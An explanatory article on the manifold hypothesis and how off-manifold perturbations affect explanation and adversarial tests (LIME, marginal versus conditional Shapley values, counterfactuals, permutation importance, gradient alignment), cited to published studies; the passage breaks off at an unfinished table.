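# Off-manifold perturbations and the realism of counterfactual and adversarial tests

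## Low-dimensional data in high-dimensional spaces, and how perturbation tests work

A perturbation test of a machine-learning model changes an input and records how the output changes. Researchers use such tests to explain individual predictions, find what a rejected loan applicant would need to change, and search for inputs on which a model fails. Some changes produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph covered in static or a personal record whose entries contradict each other. The model still returns an output, because it is a function that accepts any list of numbers of the right length, but researchers disagree about how useful that output is.

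A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the common benchmark CIFAR-10, has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. If each number is a coordinate, the picture is one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. This *ambient space* contains every possible picture of that size, and nearly all of them look like random noise. Photographs fill only a thin part of the space. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, they lie on or near a curved surface, or several surfaces, of far fewer dimensions. That surface is the *data manifold*, and a change that moves an input away from it is an *off-manifold perturbation*.

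### Why data with many coordinates can have few degrees of freedom

A few causes often generate high-dimensional data. *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2022) uses photographs of a car, taken from all sides at 5-degree intervals, as an example. Each photograph has 110,592 grey pixels, but only the camera angle changes between photographs. In a principal component analysis, which finds the straight directions along which a set of points varies most, twenty directions accounted for 91.5% of the variance. Along the first three, the photographs formed a bent and twisted loop, recognisably a distorted copy of the circle of camera positions. The loop has only one dimension, but it spans many more straight directions because it curves. This is why the hypothesis concerns curved surfaces rather than flat ones.

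*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) attributes such structure to the constraints of physical laws, and gives as further examples a solid object under changing light and the phonemes of recorded speech. The structure can also arise without physical constraints. In the statistical model of Whiteley and colleagues, each data point has a hidden location in some simple space, and each of its coordinates is a separate random function of that location, plus noise. They proved that, under some conditions, the data gather closely around a shape that mirrors the hidden space when there are many data points and far more coordinates than data points. Extra coordinates help because each is another noisy reading of the same hidden location. Wang (2025), in *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Whiteley et al*, saw the paper's main contribution as showing that low-dimensional structure can emerge from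 statistical dependence among the coordinates, so nobody has to assume it at the outset.

Neighbouring pixels in images are also correlated. Much of a photograph is sky, skin or wall, where one pixel largely predicts the next. In a large collection of natural images, Petrov and Zhaoping (2003) put the redundancy of information due to correlations between pairs of pixels at 50%, and found that correlations among three pixels added only 4%. Correlation alone flattens the cloud of data points but doesn't confine it to an exact surface, because real photographs can still vary slightly in any direction, which is why the hypothesis includes the words "on or near".

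In tables of personal or medical records, rules relate the columns to one another. A record that lists height, weight and body-mass index has three numbers but two degrees of freedom, because the index is weight divided by the square of height. Other rules forbid certain combinations, such as a six-year-old with a driving licence, without reducing the number of dimensions. Researchers who work on tables tend to call records that break either kind of rule "off-manifold", so there the term often means little more than "where no real record lies".

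### The terms, on a curve in the plane

Suppose the ambient space is a plane and all real data lie on the curve $y = x^2$. The ambient dimension is 2. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on the data manifold. Here it is 1, since a point can only move forwards or backwards along the curve. The *codimension* is the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions that leave the manifold. Here it is also 1.

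At the point (1, 1) the curve has a slope of 2, so the *tangent direction*, along the line that just touches the curve there, goes two units up for every unit across. The *orthogonal direction* is at right angles to it. A step of length 0.1 in the tangent direction ends less than 0.001 from the curve, while the same step in the orthogonal direction ends 0.1 from it, over a hundred times as far. The tangent step ends slightly off the curve because the curve bends, and for small steps this distance grows with the square of the step length.

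The same terms apply in any number of dimensions. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* that every point on a $d$-dimensional manifold has a *tangent space*, a flat $d$-dimensional set of directions in which a small step stays close to the manifold. Any change to an input splits in exactly one way into a part in the tangent space and a part orthogonal to it. For a photograph, the change from turning the camera slightly lies mostly in the tangent space, while the change from adding speckle lies mostly outside it.

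*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes images as a flat sheet halfway up a cube of possible inputs. This is a better guide to images than a curve in a plane, which has as many directions off it as along it. A classifier has to label every point in the cube, but the training images all lie in the sheet, so they don't directly constrain the labels above and below it. With real images there are thousands of such unconstrained directions.

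### How much of a random change stays on the manifold

Suppose someone adds random noise to an input, drawn independently from the same bell curve for each of $D$ coordinates. The noise is equally likely to point in any direction. How much of it lies along a manifold of dimension $d$?

Rotate the coordinate axes until the first $d$ of them span the tangent space. Noise without a preferred direction has the same statistics after the rotation, so each of the $D$ axes still carries, on average, $1/D$ of the squared length. By Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths along perpendicular axes add up. The tangent part $\varepsilon_{\text{tan}}$ of the noise $\varepsilon$ therefore has

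$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon_{\text{tan}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon\|^2} = \frac{d}{D},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many draws. Its length is about $\sqrt{d/D}$ of the whole. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) has the same argument the other way round, with a fixed vector and a random subspace.

For CIFAR-10, $D$ is 3,072. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the dataset's intrinsic dimension at 13 to 26. Such estimates are open to doubt, but if we take 20 as an illustration, the part of the noise along the manifold has 20/3,072, or 0.65%, of the noise's squared length and about 8% of its length. The orthogonal part has 99.35% of the squared length and 99.7% of the length. (The two lengths add up to more than 100% because the parts are perpendicular.) The noise therefore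 points about 85 degrees away from the manifold.

Individual draws stay close to these averages. An exercise in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) shows that the chance of the tangent share reaching $\beta$ times its average, for $\beta$ above 1, is at most $\exp[\tfrac{d}{2}(1-\beta+\ln\beta)]$. With $d = 20$, the chance of a share above 1.3% of the squared length, twice the average, is below 5%. For three times the average, it is at most about 1 in 8,000. Adding undirected noise to a small photograph will therefore almost certainly move it off the manifold.

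The share of a random vector's length that lies in the tangent space depends on the images' resolution as well as on what they depict. Bordt and colleagues generated handwritten digits with a model that had 10 adjustable inputs, so they knew the intrinsic dimension was 10. At 32 by 32 grey pixels, the share was about 10%. When they enlarged the same digits to 256 by 256 pixels, which added no content, it fell to 1.2%.

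The calculation gives the direction in which noise moves an input, but not how far. Very faint noise is just as orthogonal to the manifold as strong noise, but it leaves the input much closer to where it began. The calculation also applies only to noise without a preferred direction. Brightening a whole picture slightly, for example, changes every pixel but may hardly move the picture off the manifold.

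### Four kinds of perturbation test

**LIME.** Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, or LIME, approximate a complicated model by a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. For an image, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the model $f$ on every copy $z$, and then fits a linear model $g$ by minimising

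$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches remain, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from the original input $x$. A cap on the number of patches in $g$ keeps the explanation short. A large positive coefficient marks a patch whose presence raises the model's output. For text, the method removes words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that one of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject.

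**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In machine learning the features of an input are the team and the model's output is the winnings. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in a subset $S$, called a coalition, are known. The score of feature $i$ is its average contribution on joining, over all the orders in which the features could arrive:

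$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Suppose a model with two features outputs 0.2 with neither known, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.9 with both. The first feature adds 0.3 if it arrives first and 0.6 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The second feature's value is 0.25, and the two sum to the full rise of 0.7. Only Shapley values meet all four of these conditions: the scores sum to the full rise, a feature that never changes the output scores zero, interchangeable features score the same, and the scores for a weighted combination of models are the same combination of their scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought LIME and several other methods into this framework under the name SHAP. It also pointed out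 that most models cannot run with arbitrary features missing. Computing $v(S)$ therefore requires filling in the missing values, and the formula does not specify what to use.

**Counterfactual explanations.** A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, that receives a different prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of an applicant who learns that the bank refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have granted it on £45,000. To find the changed input $x'$, they proposed solving

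$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + \text{dist}(x, x'),$$

in which $y'$ is the desired output. One raises $\lambda$ until the output comes close enough to $y'$, while the second term keeps $x'$ near $x$. Nothing in the formula requires $x'$ to be possible. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, and asked what would give each student an average prediction. The data code race as 0 or 1, and the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Dividing each feature's change by its usual spread brought the grades back into range, but the unconstrained search still gave fractional and even negative values for race.

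An **adversarial example** is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found them by searching for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its permitted range. They succeeded with every network and every image they tried. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses essentially the same definition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how such small changes can matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight of average size $m$ and adds up the results. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the total will raise it by $\epsilon m n$. Changes of the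 same size with random signs mostly cancel, and if the weights are similar in size, they shift the total by only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is 55 times less with 3,072 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

Searching for an adversarial example is nearly the same computation as searching for a counterfactual explanation, and Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". The two searches usually measure distance differently, because a useful explanation changes a few features by amounts that a person can act on, while a typical attack changes thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see.

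### Three ways to make an unrealistic input

Adding noise is the simplest perturbation. It breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, but can have surprisingly little effect on a model. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits with a standard deviation as large as the whole range from black to white. The digits were hardly readable, yet 51% still received the right label. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 of that range reduced accuracy to zero. Two of their small networks made no errors under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than the adversarial changes that reduced their accuracy to zero. The effect of a perturbation on a model therefore depends far more on its direction than on its size.

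Blanking features is the standard step in LIME for images. A conventional image network cannot take a picture with a hole in it, so the tester fills the hole with black, grey or blur and hopes the filling is neutral. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches in ordinary photographs and ran them through ResNet-50, a widely used network. Its predictions drifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", whatever the photographs showed. It classified one picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. With a quarter of the image covered, the predictions had largely lost their connection with the original subject. A grid of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, so the network was responding to the mask as if it were part of the scene. When Jain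 and colleagues reran LIME on the same network with eight different filling colours, the patches ranked most important agreed across colours hardly better than random choices would.

Splicing joins part of one real record to part of another. Testers usually fill in the missing features in a Shapley calculation this way, keeping the features in $S$ from the record under study and taking the rest from a record drawn at random. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, call the result a spliced data point. In their example, they trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The first record supplies the marital status "never married" and the second supplies the relationship "husband". Checking each column separately would find nothing wrong, but the two entries contradict each other, so the network can learn hardly anything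 from the training data about the income of a never-married husband. It still produces a prediction for him, and that prediction is included in the average used to calculate the Shapley values.

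## The case for testing models only on realistic inputs

Training fits a model's outputs to the training data. Where there are no data, the fit does not constrain the output, which then depends on the type of model, the random values training started from, and other details that nobody chose with such inputs in mind. Many researchers conclude that a test should use only inputs that could occur. A lender, for example, wants to know how its model treats applicants, and no applicant is both a husband and never married. An importance score that includes such cases in its average combines how the model treats real applicants with how it extrapolates to impossible ones, and the user cannot separate the two.

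An impossible input may have no correct output. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which is the best possible classifier, calculates the probability of each class from how often such an input occurs in each class. If the classes are equally common, the probability of class $i$ is $p(x \mid i) / \sum_j p(x \mid j)$. Away from the data manifold every term is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) note in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that the ideal classifier is undefined there. When a network labels a flatworm covered in black squares a crossword puzzle, the distribution of real photographs does not determine whether the label is wrong.

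### How models extrapolate

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, is one of the oldest perturbation tests. The tester shuffles one column of a table, so that each record receives another record's value for that feature, and measures how much the model's error rises. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a table that also records sex produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

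To see what this does to the scores, they simulated data for which they knew the right answer. Ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, determined the outcome through

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

Hooker and Mentch fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a small neural network and a linear model to 2,000 records, and repeated this 50 times. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three models. They then gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ a correlation of 0.9. For the forest and the network, permutation importance now ranked these two above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The ranking for the linear model stayed correct because the true relationship was linear, so the model extrapolated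 correctly. The error requires both correlated features and a flexible model, which is a very common combination. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

A simpler simulation shows where the error comes from. Hooker and Mentch let the outcome depend on $x_1$ alone and again correlated $x_1$ with $x_2$, so the records lay along the diagonal of a square. Shuffling $x_2$ scatters the test points over the whole square, including the corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low. A decision tree divides the square into boxes and predicts, for each box, the average outcome of the training records inside it. A box that covers the empty corner must also include records from the diagonal. In some trees these are records where both features are high, and in others they are records where both are low. The forest averages these trees,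 so in the corner its prediction falls as $x_2$ falls, although $x_2$ has no influence on the outcome. Neural networks had a different problem, as the predictions of 100 networks varied much more away from the diagonal than along it. This variation also makes an irrelevant feature look important.

A tester can avoid the empty corners of the feature space by drawing replacement values from those that are likely given the record's other features, or by retraining the model without the feature and measuring how much worse it does. Hooker and Mentch tried four such methods, which all ranked the features in about the same order. All four also lowered the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$, because each can largely stand in for the other. For a linear model, the conditional version of the score is proportional to the squared coefficient times the variance that remains in the feature once the others are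 known. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, 19% of the variance remains, so each would score about a fifth as much as an independent feature with the same coefficient and spread. Such a score measures what a feature adds to the others, so it is a poor guide to the size of the feature's coefficient.

The methods can also disagree on real data. In hourly records of bicycle hire, the usual permutation score ranked temperature among the important features, but temperature ranked as quite unimportant when its column was shuffled and the model retrained. Nobody knows the true ranking, so the example doesn't show which method is right.

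Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that the shuffling used in permutation importance can create records of retired children and people who finished school before they were born. One of their remedies rescales each feature to a normal distribution, predicts it from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the result back to the original scale. In a test on two features with a correlation of 0.95, ordinary shuffling scattered points far from the data, and shuffling the errors without rescaling still put some points outside the possible range. With rescaling, all the new points stayed among the original ones. They proved that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the rescaled features are jointly normal, but many real tables don't meet that condition.

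### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

The same choice arises in a Shapley calculation, which needs the model's output when only the features in a coalition $S$ are known. Let $x$ be the record under study and $X$ a record drawn at random from the data. The two usual definitions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr] \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

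The marginal value function splices in the missing features from other records and averages the model's output over all the records that could supply them. The conditional value function averages the output only over records that share the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that the two agree only when the features are independent. The standard implementation of SHAP uses the marginal value function.

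Suppose that two columns of a table always agree, so that $x_1 = x_2$ in every record, and that both have mean zero. Take the model

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + K(x_1 - x_2).$$

On every real record the second term is zero, so the prediction is $x_1$. No amount of such data can determine $K$, because every value of $K$ gives the same training error. With $K = 10$ the model is $11x_1 - 10x_2$, and at the record $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the two value functions are as follows.

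| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 11 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | −10 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal column, $x_1$ contributes 11 whether it is added first (from 0 to 11) or second (from −10 to 1), so its Shapley value is 11. The value for $x_2$ is −10. In the conditional column, the feature added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Raising $K$ to 1,000 would change the marginal values to 1,001 and −1,000 without changing any prediction on real data. If an applicant were told that the second feature had counted heavily against the application, that explanation would reflect the size of $K$, which never affected any applicant.

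When $K = 0$, the model does not use $x_2$, but the conditional values are still 0.5 and 0.5. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) accept this in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, where they take conditional values to measure how much a model depends on the information a feature carries, even if that information enters the formula through another feature. Frye and colleagues found a similar effect in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, using a network trained on census data. Marginal values gave the marital status feature more weight than the relationship feature, but conditional values gave the two equal weight because each almost determines the other.

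The ambiguity in $K$ generalizes. If data with $n$ features lie on a manifold of dimension $d$, then $n - d$ equations hold for every real record, such as $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ above. Adding a multiple of any of these equations to any of the model's $n$ inputs doesn't change its output on real data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues count $n(n-d)$ independent ways to modify the model this way. The resulting models have different marginal Shapley values but the same conditional ones.

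They demonstrated this by training another network to predict income from the census data. They then trained it further with a penalty on any change in output when only the entry for sex changed. The retrained network had the same accuracy as the original and gave the same prediction for over 98.5% of people. The marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values hardly changed. A developer could use the same method to hide a model's reliance on sex.

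### Experiments with a known answer

Those results show that the two kinds of Shapley value differ, but not which is right. To find out, Frye and colleagues made 10,000 artificial records of 20 features each. In a normal record, all 20 features are noisy readings of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of records that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite number. A standard outlier detector, an isolation forest, identified every outlier. A correct explanation should give the first five features the five largest Shapley values, because they make the record an outlier.

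Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Splicing caused the marginal failures. About half the records have the opposite hidden number, and filling in missing features from one of those creates a new mismatch, which the detector correctly flags as an outlier. The experiment is close to the worst case for splicing, because the model's only task is to detect broken correlations. It also gave the conditional method the exact distribution of the data, which nobody has in practice.

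Marginal values can also misstate how useful a feature is overall. Shapley values for the correct class, averaged over a dataset, add up to the model's accuracy above a baseline, so each feature's average should be its share of that accuracy. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, was older than the median from eight physical measurements. Four are weights and three are lengths, and these all rise together as the animal grows. One feature had a large negative marginal value, as if the network would be more accurate without it, while the conditional values were all positive.

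In another experiment, they predicted whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features, and calculated Shapley values from each forest's accuracy. The results matched the conditional values of a single forest trained on all ten features, but not its marginal values. A good model should produce this match, because if $f$ gives the true probability of each outcome, then $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the true probability given only the features in $S$, which is also what a model trained on those features alone would learn. The match makes conditional values useful for deciding which data to collect. It also means that two equally good models will receive nearly the same explanation, even if they compute their answers in quite different ways.

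### Learning the conditional value function

If a model takes ten yes-or-no features, a tester can find real records that share any given combination of answers and average the model's output over them. This doesn't work for pixels or precise measurements because no two records match, so Frye and colleagues developed two ways to learn the average.

Their supervised method trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the first model's output from incomplete records. Each training step takes a real record, draws a coalition $S$ at random with the weights of the Shapley formula, and replaces the features outside $S$ with a special value such as −1, which never occurs in the data. It then adjusts the surrogate $h$ to reduce

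$$\bigl(f(x) - h(x_S)\bigr)^2 .$$

The surrogate has no access to the hidden features, so the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of $f$ over all records that share the visible features. This mean is $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$.

The other method learns to complete the records themselves, using a variational autoencoder. An encoder network compresses each record to a few numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder network rebuilds the record from the code. Frye and colleagues added a third network, which takes an incomplete record and estimates which codes the complete one might have had. To compute $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$, one samples several of these codes, decodes each into a full record, and averages $f$ over the records. Unlike a surrogate, which works only for the model it imitates, the trained system works for any model of the same data, but it needed about ten times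 as many runs of the model to reach the same precision.

To compare the methods, Frye and colleagues measured the average squared error in predicting the model's full output from an incomplete record.

| Data | Splicing | Autoencoder | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

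The error cannot reach zero, because the visible features don't determine the output. For drug use, where Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible error, it was 0.0436, and the surrogate almost reached it. The conditional value function has the smallest possible error by this measure, so splicing was bound to do worse. The table shows how closely each method approximates that function, not whether it is the right one to use. On the census data, the autoencoder was only slightly better than splicing, so a user who chooses conditional values may still get only a rough approximation.

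For the handwritten digits, conditional values highlighted the digit's strokes and a few informative gaps, while marginal values were fainter and spread over the whole image. The network could recognize a spliced digit only when nearly all its pixels came from the original, so the marginal values came mainly from very large coalitions.

### Filling in parts of a photograph

Photographs have far more pixels than these digits, but generative models can complete them convincingly. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) used a network trained to repair photographs to fill in missing regions based on the remaining pixels, whereas earlier methods filled them with grey or a blur. Averaging the classifier's output over many such repairs would give the conditional value function, with pixels as the features.

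Their method, FIDO, searches for the smallest part of a picture that is enough for the classifier to recognise its subject. Every pixel $u$ has a probability $\theta_u$ of staying in the picture. The method draws a random mask $z$ from these probabilities, has the generator fill in the missing pixels, and runs the classifier on the completed picture $\tilde{x}_z$. It then adjusts the probabilities to minimise

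$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[-s(\tilde{x}_z) + \lambda\,|z|\bigr],$$

where $s$ is the classifier's score for the correct class (the logarithm of the odds), $|z|$ is the number of original pixels that remain, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours small regions. The final probabilities form a map of the important pixels.

Chang and colleagues also tried the reverse search, for the smallest region whose replacement destroys the classifier's confidence. It produced more stray marks on the map. The classifier had 1,000 classes, and raising the score of any other class lowers the score of the correct one, so the search could succeed with small, meaningless changes, much as an adversarial attack does.

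Chang and colleagues evaluated the maps on 50,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet. One test draws the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarges its contents to full size and runs the classifier again. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the picture minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so it is low when the classifier still recognises the object from a small box. FIDO scored −0.021 with the generator, 0.766 with blur and 0.836 with the average colour. The best earlier method scored 0.076. Another test compares the box with one that people drew around the object. FIDO's error rate on this test was 57.0% with the generator and 51.6% with blur, both worse than the 46.9% achieved by drawing a box in the middle of every picture. They replied that people outline whole objects, while a classifier may need only a bird's head or the net around a fish.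 This is plausible, but it means that the case for FIDO depends on tests that favour compact maps.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that FIDO can be only as good as its generator. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argued that generative filling constrains the explanations too strongly, and replaced it with knockoffs, artificial features built to have the same correlations as the real ones. Any such method also makes the explanation depend on a second model, a problem it shares with counterfactual explanations made by generative models.

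### Gradients along the data and away from it

Even explanations that barely change the input can depend on how a model behaves away from the data. The *gradient* of a model's output lists how fast the output would rise with each feature, starting from a real input. Hooker and Mentch count gradient methods among those that don't extrapolate, but a gradient is a direction in the ambient space, where most directions lead away from the data. For the model $g$ with $K = 10$, the gradient is $(11, -10)$. Its component along the data, where $x_1 = x_2$, is only $(0.5, 0.5)$. The remaining component, $(10.5, -10.5)$, makes up nearly all of the gradient's length and depends entirely on the arbitrary $K$.

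Bordt and colleagues investigated whether people find gradients easier to understand when more of their length lies along the data manifold. Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so they used images of digits generated by the decoder of a variational autoencoder. These images lie on a known ten-dimensional surface, and differentiating the decoder gives the tangent space at each image. They then trained a classifier on the images to over 99% accuracy and measured what fraction of each attribution's length lay in the tangent space.

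The component of the classifier's gradient along the manifold averaged 0.31 of the gradient's length, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Only about a tenth of the gradient's squared length therefore lay along the manifold. Multiplying the gradient by the image, a common method called Input × Gradient, raised the fraction of length to 0.40. Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarially changed images with their correct labels, raised the gradient's fraction to 0.68.

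The tangent part of an attribution showed recognisable pieces of digits. For a 3, for example, it marked the places where extra strokes would make an 8. The orthogonal part looked like unrelated spots. Bordt and colleagues then asked people to compare images without telling them what the images were. In 600 comparisons of a tangent part with an orthogonal part, people judged the tangent part more structured 580 times and the orthogonal part never. When people compared two complete attributions for the same digit, they chose the one with the larger tangent fraction 315 times and the other 143 times, although the average fractions were close, at 0.38 and 0.32. For small colour photographs, people said in 217 of 300 answers that Input × Gradient highlighted the object better, and in 36 that the plain gradient did. The tangent space for these photographs was only an estimate from an autoencoder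 with 144 latent dimensions.

These are judgements of how an attribution looks, and an attribution can look sensible without describing the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured, though it has nothing to do with the classifier. They regard alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. In the first version of their paper, from 2022, they predicted that aligned attributions would be more "structured and explanatory". In the 2023 version, they changed this to more "perceptually-aligned", a narrower claim that is closer to what the participants judged.

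The claim that alignment is necessary is partly a view about what counts as an explanation. In the 2022 version, Bordt and colleagues hold that the orthogonal part doesn't explain anything, even if it strongly affects the model. Someone who wants to know everything that can change a model's output would disagree, and no user study could settle that disagreement.

Bordt and colleagues proved that a classifier can make no errors even when its gradient lies along the data manifold for only about half the data and at right angles to it for the rest. In their experiments, the fraction of the gradient lying along the manifold rose quickly early in training. It then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely, but adversarial training prevented this fall.

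### Why robust models have readable gradients

Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect of adversarial training. They call a model off-manifold robust if noise at right angles to the manifold accounts for little of its total response to noise. For very faint noise $u$, the output changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average squared change is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2$. With only the off-manifold part of the noise it is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$, where $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$ is the orthogonal part of the gradient. The share of the response that comes from off-manifold noise is therefore

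$$\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2},$$

which is also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. For faint noise, being robust off the manifold and having a gradient that points along it are the same property.

Robust training makes a model less sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it, even though it discourages sensitivity in all directions equally. One form of robust training adds a penalty $\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2$ to the training error. By Pythagoras's theorem, this penalty is the sum of $\lambda\|\nabla f_{\text{on}}\|^2$, for sensitivity along the manifold, and $\lambda\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$, for sensitivity perpendicular to it. Reducing the first term makes predictions worse, because the model needs some sensitivity along the manifold to distinguish one class from another, but reducing the second doesn't increase the training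 error, because no training example lies in those directions.

The gradient of the model $g$, for example, is $(1 + K, -K)$. Every $K$ fits the data equally well, so even a tiny penalty selects the $K$ that minimises $(1+K)^2 + K^2$. The minimum is at $K = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, where the model becomes $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. Its gradient lies along the data, and its marginal Shapley values at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ are 0.5 and 0.5, the same as the conditional ones. In this case, choosing a suitable model removes the disagreement between the two tests.

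Srinivas and colleagues looked for the same pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10, using three kinds of robust training at many strengths. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to noise along the manifold. As the robust training got stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell while sensitivity to noise along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

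They also measured how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with the direction in which a generative model would change the image to make it more typical of its class. The two were most similar at intermediate strengths, where the networks were still accurate and already robust off the manifold, and less similar in ordinary networks and excessively robust ones.

A realistic change can still be irrelevant to the task. The background behind a cat may vary along the data manifold, but an ideal classifier of cats and dogs would not depend on it if both animals appear in front of the same backgrounds. Srinivas and colleagues proved, under their assumptions, that the gradient of such a classifier is confined to the parts of the image that carry information about the label. To test real networks, they added an uninformative letter A to images of digits. An ordinary network was less sensitive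 to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

They have not proved that robust training must have these effects in deep networks. Their result that robustness and alignment are equivalent also holds only for very faint noise. Extending it to larger changes, such as black patches or spliced records, would require assumptions about how sharply the data manifold curves.

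## The case for testing models on any input

Researchers who defend unrealistic test inputs want to know what a model computes. A model produces a definite output for every input it accepts, including a record that lists someone as both a husband and never married. That record has no correct label, but the researchers don't need one to find out which columns affect the model's output.

The usual way to find a cause is to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Suppose a hall has one lamp and two switches, and the residents always flip both switches together. Watching them won't show which switch controls the lamp. Finding out requires flipping one switch alone, which puts the switches in a combination that has never occurred before. Correlated features pose the same problem. To separate their effects, a tester has to create combinations that the data lack.

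### An unused feature that gets credit

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ does not depend on its second feature. In this example, both features have a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is $\rho$. Given only $x_2$, the expected value of $x_1$ is therefore $\rho x_2$. Unlike the marginal value function, the conditional one uses this relationship.

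| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
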